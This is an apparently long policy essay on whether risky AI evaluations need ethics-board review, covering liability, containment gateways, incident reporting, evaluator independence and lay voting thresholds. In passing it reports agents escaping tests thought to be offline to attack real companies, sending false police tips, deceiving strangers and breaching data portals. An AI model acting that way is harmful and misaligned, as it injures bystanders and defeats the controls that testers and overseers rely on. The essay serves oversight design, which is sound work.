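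An evaluator could avoid most of the delay by getting approval for its test environment, monitoring and instructions before the model arrives. The committee would then need only a day or two to consider what is new about the model. This would work well for a standard hacking test that a firm runs every month, but badly for a test designed because the new model has done something strange.

The delay would also hurt evaluators but not developers. If a review takes three weeks and the developer can release its model in two, the evaluator loses its chance to test the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies "have all the bargaining power" and that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. If a law did that and also made the release wait for the results, the developer would have good reason to submit its information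 to the committee early.

A related worry is that requiring ethics review would reduce testing. If a company had to justify each dangerous-capability test to a committee but could release a model without testing it, the company might choose not to find out what the model can do. The public could then be worse off. This is the best objection to requiring ethics review by itself, and it applies fully wherever testing is optional.

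The objection that required ethics review discourages testing is weaker where testing is compulsory, as it is for the most capable models under the EU's AI Act. About three in four Californians want the government to require testing of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey reported by Jefferson Public Radio, and a bill in Congress called the Frontier Act would require it nationally. A legislature that wants both safer tests and plenty of them should probably require testing before it requires ethics review, or require both in the same law. Otherwise the review requirement would burden only the companies that look for problems. Fist and colleagues similarly say that AI rules should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries.

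### Testing abroad

An evaluator can rent computers in another country within minutes, so a cyber test is much easier to move than a biology laboratory. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditor laws because it feared a patchwork of rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Its members would have more reason to object to a law that covered only tests run on servers in one state.

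Drug regulation suggests one way to cover tests run abroad. The American drug regulator accepts evidence from foreign trials that it did not authorise in advance, but only under conditions that include review by an independent ethics committee. A drug company therefore can't escape ethics review by running its trial in Poland. An AI law could similarly require any company selling a model in the country to show that a committee had reviewed the risky tests of that model, wherever they took place. This would work for a large market such as California or the EU, but companies might stop selling in a small country rather than comply.

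It would not reach an evaluator that sells nothing, such as a foreign research group testing a free model on its own computers. Only cooperation between governments could close that gap. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that an international framework will be very hard to create before the United States has one of its own.

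### Approval as a shield

A company whose agent injured somebody could point to the committee's approval and say that it had done everything the law required. Companies can already get similar credit under one of California's 2026 laws, where an audit can help reduce their liability, as Mondaq notes. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues found that when the law requires assessments, organisations tend to do the minimum needed to comply, and assessors find it harder to get support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show.

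Both views could be right, because a strict rule prevents the most superficial compliance but leaves a company that has met it with less reason to do more. In an ethics review, a company might do the minimum by answering every question on the form while leaving out an engineer's concern about the network.

A statute could provide that approval is no defence against a claim by an injured outsider. The application would then be more likely to count against the company, because it would record what the company knew. A company that had told the committee its agents sometimes deceive strangers could hardly argue in court that the deception was unforeseeable. However, companies might write vaguer applications on their lawyers' advice, so the law would also need penalties for leaving out known dangers.

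A legal rule could do less to stop ethics approval from protecting a test from public criticism. As in the Zurich case, a newspaper reader who sees that a committee "approved" a test usually won't know what the committee checked.

### Secrecy, and the meaning of "risky"

A complete application for ethics review might describe an unreleased model, a hospital's weak points and the most effective known way to bypass a safety filter. If a dozen committees held such files, criminals and foreign governments would have more places to steal them from. Developers might also fear that a committee member would pass their plans to a competitor.

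Regulators already handle information like this. California exempts companies' reports of critical incidents from its public records law, and the expert group wants evaluators to give the state their findings without redactions. A few well-protected committees could work the same way. This would lose some public trust, because outsiders couldn't check why a committee approved a test until it could safely publish its reasons.

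Another objection is that nobody can define a risky test precisely enough for a statute. According to Xinhua, when Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he complained that it set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether it was used in a high-risk setting. The same complaint would apply to a law that required review for every test of a large model.

This problem is much smaller for a law that depends on features an outsider can check, such as what the agent can access. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, an agent that can only search a library catalogue does have outside access, but it would not warrant a full committee meeting. Tax and planning laws also face borderline cases, and usually handle them through exemptions, guidance and a quick way to ask for a ruling.

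### Alternatives to prior review

Someone who accepts that tests can endanger strangers might still prefer a cheaper or simpler remedy than ethics review. Some of the main alternatives take effect before anyone is harmed, and others only afterwards.

| Alternative | Who supports it | When it acts | Can it stop a test beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Attorney General Rob Bonta; Stein and Harris, two commentators on AI policy | After harm | No, though it may deter one |
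| Containment standards | NIST and two other federal agencies, as voluntary practice | Before and during the test | Yes, if compulsory and the set-up fails an inspection |
| Incident reporting | OpenAI's Sam Altman; the Super Intelligence Force; Becerra | After an incident | No |
| Licensed evaluators | California's expert group | Before the test | Only by refusing or revoking a licence |
| Review required by funders | Bernstein and colleagues, for university research | Before the test | Yes, if the evaluator needs the money |

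Liability places no burden on evaluators until something goes wrong, and it leaves them free to decide how to prevent harm. Bonta alleges in his suit that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. If the case reaches a judgment, the court may have to decide how careful an AI tester must be, and other developers would take note. But Stein and Harris (2025), who argue in *California Governor’s Report Sidesteps AI Liability* for letting injured people hold AI companies responsible, warn that court cases on AI liability could take from a few years to more than a decade.

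Liability also works poorly for small or hidden injuries. A maintainer who wastes an afternoon on a fake contributor won't hire a lawyer, and an organisation can't sue over a break-in it never notices. Criminal law has gaps as well. Pennsylvania punishes "a person" who knowingly gives the police false information, as Geo News points out, and it's far from clear who that person is when a model sends the tip.

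Compulsory containment standards are probably the strongest alternative to ethics review for hacking tests. The federal practices recommend giving an agent the least access it needs, using a new machine for each test, and sending all traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only listed sites. They also tell evaluators to expect agents to find any mistake in the set-up. A working gateway would have stopped Claude from reaching real companies, even though everybody believed Claude was offline. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that the gateway worked, which would take less time than a committee would need to read the application.

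A checklist is less useful when the danger is part of the test's design. Network standards can't determine whether a company may mislead sixty students about what they are learning or let an agent lie to real receptionists. They can also overlook the people an agent affects. The executive writing in TechRadar complains that the federal practices address organisations that train or test agents, although none of the victims was doing either when an agent reached them.

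Incident reporting has the widest support, perhaps because it requires the least of companies. Altman told the United Nations that fast and accurate reports would let the world "learn from failures before they become catastrophes". But reports have often been slow. According to TechRadar's figures, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agent breached a health data portal, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. California's proposed 48-hour limit might not help much if it runs only from when a company discovers the incident. Anthropic, for example, took 72 days to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

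Still, reporting would make every other remedy work better by giving committees, courts and inspectors an estimate of how often tests go wrong. The estimate would include near misses, which the federal practices define as events that came close to being incidents. The committee in Leeds had to take its estimate from a single AISI test.

Licensing restricts who may evaluate AI but not what they may do, so a licensed evaluator could still run an unsafe test. Its current supporters mainly want evaluators to be competent and independent. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares companies that choose their own evaluators to the bond sellers who could shop for a good credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis.

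If California licenses evaluators, as its experts recommend, it could make ethics review of risky tests a condition of the licence. This would create a statutory duty without a separate law on ethics committees. The condition would bind outside evaluators but not a developer's own staff, who can run equally dangerous tests. Developers might then bring their riskiest tests in-house, where fewer outsiders would see them.

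Review backed by funders, as at Stanford, requires no law, but it doesn't affect companies that pay for their own tests. Siegel-Singh's proposal could extend review to them. She wants companies and governments to pool the money that pays evaluators, which Anthropic has endorsed, and whoever managed the pool could require an ethics review for every payment. Companies would have to agree to join, and the Trump administration has so far preferred to let them make voluntary promises. Six companies signed one at the White House that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices.

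## Independence and lay seats on a board that reviews AI tests

If a legislature required ethics review of risky AI tests, companies could still weaken the review by controlling the reviewers. A board's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can dismiss its members, who controls the information they see, and who decides what they may publish. A board can be independent in only some of these respects. Lay members may also have too few votes to stop a test, even if nobody can bribe or sack them.

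### Five parts of independence

The best recent evidence comes from embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside an AI company to check its safety claims. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give these evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. An ethics board would have to settle much the same questions with the same companies, although embedded evaluators do not approve tests.

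Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which worries experts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A company that can choose its reviewers doesn't need to corrupt them, because an honest reviewer who rarely objects may suit it just as well.

Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially, but it pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also chose METR, but doesn't pay it because METR takes no money from AI companies. Paying reviewers through a trust protects their independence less than it seems to if only one company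 funds the trust. Meta, for example, is still the sole contributor to the trust behind its Oversight Board, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and security.

The power to dismiss people affects witnesses as well as reviewers. OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a board whose own members were fully protected from dismissal would still learn little from engineers who were afraid to talk to it.

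Reviewers may also hold back because they want companies to keep inviting them. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI. They stood by their findings but said that their judgement calls in the report had been shaped by the risk of deterring developers from bringing in evaluators after serious incidents. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* reports that a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after noticing gaps.

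OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded evaluators in November. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to talk to other employees.

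By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had limited the evaluation to part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, which covered the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), and that Apollo could ask for more. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. An ethics board could avoid some such arguments by listing the documents it needs before it accepts an application.

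Evaluators' rights to publish also vary. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. In the upper two, Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, which evaluators may challenge publicly. METR is in the top tier. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, under which OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. An ethics board should have at least that right, so that readers can see where evidence is missing.

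### An employee committee, a paid outside board and a state board

The table shows who would hold each power if the law or a contract did nothing to change it.

| | Employee committee | Paid outside board | State board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The company's managers | The company | Ministers or officials |
| Who pays them? | The company, through their salaries | The company, through fees | The government |
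| Who can dismiss them? | The company's managers | The company, by ending the contract | Ministers or officials |
| Who controls the information? | The company, though members can ask colleagues | The company | The company, unless the board can demand documents |
| Who decides what they publish? | The company | The company, through the contract | The government |

An employee committee is weak in every row except information, where it may be the strongest. An engineer on the committee can check directly whether the test network can reach the internet. An outside board would have to ask someone else to check and trust the answer.

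A contract can fix several weaknesses of a paid outside board, for instance by requiring a separate appointing panel, shared costs and fixed terms. But the company would still know much more than the board about its tests, and a contract gives the board no way to search for a document that the company hasn't mentioned.

If a legislature gave a state board power to demand documents and enter premises, the board would be fairly independent of the companies, but not necessarily of the government. The American centre that tests AI models for safety, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department. It doesn't approve tests, but its recent history is a warning for such a board. In April 2026 it hired a director who was fired within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes two former officials who said the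 centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

A board that must sometimes refuse a test the government wants needs independence more than the influence and money that some people think the centre could gain by being closer to the president. That closeness might help an advisory body. A law could protect a state board's independence with fixed terms, a levy on developers and a duty to publish its reasons. The board would need those protections most when the government ran the test itself, as AISI did in July.

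### What the evaluators' letter and "Who Can Say No?" require

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter on embedded evaluators, published in September 2026 as AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and by October there were more than 200. They want AI companies to meet five conditions:

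1. Evaluators are independent. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Several organisations with different views and deep technical expertise take part, and can explain where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings and access. They can talk freely to the company's directors and publish their evidence, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit.
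4. Companies don't retaliate, for example by suing evaluators or cutting off their funding over an unflattering finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

The first, third and fourth conditions would suit an ethics board with almost no changes. A ban on payments that depend on findings would become a ban on payments that depend on approval. That ban wouldn't stop a company from paying a flat fee and choosing another board the following year, so the promise of continued funding matters more.

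The fifth condition requires more access than an ethics board needs. To review a hacking test, members need to see the plan, the network's settings and reports of the model's past misbehaviour, and to talk privately with the engineers. They don't need to browse every internal system, and letting them do so would make leaks more likely. The second condition applies in part. A board needs technical experts, but it also has to decide which risks strangers should have to bear, and technical expertise isn't enough to decide that.

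Many signatories run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so the letter partly sets out the terms they would like to work under. That doesn't make the terms wrong, but it may help explain why they focus on evaluators' freedom and include little about the people evaluations might hurt.

In October the lawyer Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations would create meaningful oversight. Just Security, which published the article, said in its summary that more needs to be done to make evaluation "meaningful, viable, effective, and transparent". A week before the article appeared, Anthropic announced its tiers for evaluators. The tiers settle some questions about publication, but Anthropic still decides which tier an evaluator belongs in.

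In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to name the people who can stop a dangerous decision, and they provide a term sheet for an independent body that would judge the companies' answers. The body would have five to seven members: one each from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI, with up to two more. No laboratory or fund being judged could have a seat.

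Under the term sheet, members would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. A levy on AI companies and investors would pay them, with no contributor providing more than 20%, so the body would need at least five contributors and would lose at most a fifth of its income if one left. Funders would have to commit two years of money before the body published its first judgement. These are good rules for an ethics board. The main omission is who chooses the members.

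The body could publish its judgements but not stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues give that power to a separate supervisor inside each company, who could halt actions such as letting agents operate outside a sandbox. An ethics board for risky tests would need funding and fixed terms like the body's, and a power to block them like the supervisor's. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a record of the supervisor's decisions not to act, which would be useful for a board that approved nearly everything. Three of the four researchers disclose a commercial interest in the subject because they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

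Neither the letter nor the term sheet reserves a lay seat. The seat for an industry that uses AI comes closest, since a hospital manager, for example, might know how a break-in affects patients. But hospitals also benefit from better AI, and the manager would be there as a professional. Even the community member on Jordan's proposed AI committees had to be an expert in AI. Anyone arguing for lay seats on an AI board therefore has to draw on medicine and biology.

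### Reasons for lay members, and objections

One reason to include lay members is that bystanders can't consent before a test, so perhaps a lay member should decide on their behalf. This would not strictly be consent, because one stranger can't waive another's rights. A lay member can only judge whether an ordinary person would find the risk acceptable. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that a patient's consent counts only if the patient could have refused. By that standard, a lay member's approval is a poor substitute for a bystander's consent if the member can't stop the test.

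It is also unclear whom a lay member would represent, since bystanders to AI tests don't form a community that could elect one. A board could instead choose lay members by lot, like a jury. Rosenbacke and colleagues include the jury among fifty precedents for their proposals, commenting that "the right to say no was never reserved for experts." A jury doesn't represent anybody in particular, and people accept it partly because neither side picked its members for their opinions. But a jury hears lawyers argue for both sides, while an AI board might hear only from the evaluator.

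Lay members may ask plain questions that experts skip. "How do you know it's offline?" would have been an excellent question about the tests in which Claude attacked real companies. A network engineer could have asked it too, but might have worried about insulting a colleague. However, Brundage and colleagues argue that many details relevant to safety need expert interpretation, and a librarian given a 40-page network log can't tell whether it shows that the test was offline. Lay members would need a technical adviser whom the evaluator doesn't employ. Even then, the board shouldn't rely mainly on them to catch a badly built sandbox.

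Lay members could be more useful against professional habit. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a writer connected with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation organisations aren't independent of AI companies. That is too sweeping, since some of them refuse the companies' money, but financial ties aren't the only kind. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the people able to supervise a laboratory have often worked for one, or will. They may therefore share its habits. A lay member doesn't, at least in the first year, but neither does an air accident investigator, who would also know a lot about how safety systems fail. Professional habit is therefore a better argument for appointing people from outside the field than for appointing lay people.

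Defenders of lay seats also expect them to increase public trust, though there is almost no evidence from research on medical committees that they do. If a lay member can't affect the outcome, any trust she creates is misplaced. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, told the Associated Press that decisions about AI safety should be explained in public. A board that published good reasons for its decisions would probably deserve more trust, even without lay members, than a board that had them but published nothing.

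The need for secrecy is a serious objection to lay members, because an application might contain working methods of attack. But lay members aren't obviously the worst risk. AI companies worry that evaluators will take confidential information to rivals, and the measures under discussion include barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters. A lay member such as a school cook is unlikely to get a job at a rival laboratory. She might be easier for a spy to trick, though, and she would need secure equipment and training to use it.

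### What lay votes are worth on a board of nine

Critics also fear that lay members will be there only for show. Whether they are depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose a board has nine members, all of whom attend, and approving a test takes k votes. A group that votes together can block approval if the members outside it number fewer than k. The smallest group that can do this has

9 − k + 1 = 10 − k members.

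If approval requires five votes, five members can block a test. If it requires six, four can, and if it requires seven, three can. The table shows how many other members the lay members would have to persuade if they voted together.

| Lay members | Allies needed if approval takes 5 votes | If it takes 6 | If it takes 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | None |
| 5 | None | None | None |

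On a nine-member board, three lay members can block a test by themselves if approval takes seven votes, but not if it takes five or six, because the six other members can supply those votes. If approval takes six votes, the three lay members need only one expert to join them to block a test. Five lay members can block a test under any of these rules.

If approval takes five votes, five lay members can also approve a test by themselves, even if all four experts think the sandbox will leak. Requiring seven votes would prevent this, because the lay members would need the votes of two experts. Denmark's double majority would also prevent it, because the experts would have to approve the test separately. But a seven-vote rule lets any three members block a test, so the board would probably reject more good tests as well as more bad ones.

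The table assumes that the lay members agree. Suppose a test is unacceptable and each of three lay members has a 60% chance of recognising this, independently of the others. The chance that all three vote against it is 0.6³, or about 22%, while the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. In practice they would hear the same presentation and talk to each other, so the gap would be smaller. Still, a lay member's ability to raise a doubt and get a proper answer may be worth more than the group's veto. The board could let any member postpone a vote once, for up to a week, to demand a specific piece of evidence.

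Absences can change the result as well. Suppose the law required approval from at least three-quarters of the members present. With all nine present, approval takes seven votes, so the three lay members can block a test. If one lay member is absent, approval takes only six votes, and the six experts can approve the test without any lay support. A fixed requirement of seven votes would avoid this, because absences would not lower the number of votes needed.

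### Making lay seats useful

Reserving two or more seats is an easy improvement on reserving one, because a lay member who doesn't understand a term can see that another doesn't either. But even under the seven-vote rule, two lay members need another member's support to block a test, so a legislature that wants a lay veto must set the number of lay seats and the voting threshold together.

A quorum rule could require at least two lay members at every board meeting. This would stop a company from scheduling a difficult case for when lay members are away. It would also let lay members delay a test by not attending, but trained substitutes could prevent this. A quorum only guarantees that lay members attend, so it can't make up for a voting rule that lets the other members ignore them.

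Training should cover the vocabulary and some real cases. New members could read the plan for a test that went wrong, write down their questions, and then find out what happened. Someone other than the companies should teach the course, or lay members may learn the industry's view of which risks are normal. Lay members would still need the technical adviser, because training can't make them security engineers.

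Security clearance would let lay members read the same files as other members. But checks can take a long time, and if the government decides who passes, it gains a say in who sits on the board. Some lay members could work without clearance if the board's security staff removed the most dangerous details from their copies. A member can judge whether an agent should be able to message strangers even if she doesn't know which prompt defeats the model's filters. But she needs to know what kind of information was removed, and a cleared member should confirm that it wouldn't affect her decision.

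Paying lay members would bring in people who can't afford to volunteer. If three lay members each spent 12 hours on a test and earned £25 an hour, their fees would add £900, or 3%, to the cost of a £30,000 review. The money should come from a pooled fund, and a member's fee shouldn't depend on her vote or on how many tests the board approves. If fees were very high, members might avoid any argument that could put their reappointment at risk.

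Publishing dissents would help outvoted members. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* suggests that an independent security expert could decide what an evaluator must withhold from the public, while the existence of any material disagreement stays on the record. An ethics board could do the same. A lay member might write, "I voted no because nobody would be watching the agents overnight," which wouldn't help a hacker. If the test then went wrong overnight, the board would struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the risk. The dissent wouldn't stop that test, but it might make the board more careful with the next one.

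A separate citizens' panel would suit broader questions, such as whether an evaluator may ever let an agent deceive people who haven't agreed to take part. Its members could hear from experts on both sides, as the Cambridge residents did, and would seldom need to see secret files. But a panel that met twice a year couldn't review individual tests, and the experts on the main board might interpret its rules generously. If the panel decided that agents could contact strangers only when the harm would be "trivial", somebody would still have to decide whether taking up an afternoon of a maintainer's time was trivial. A lay member of the main board could at least object if the experts seemed to be interpreting the rule to suit themselves.
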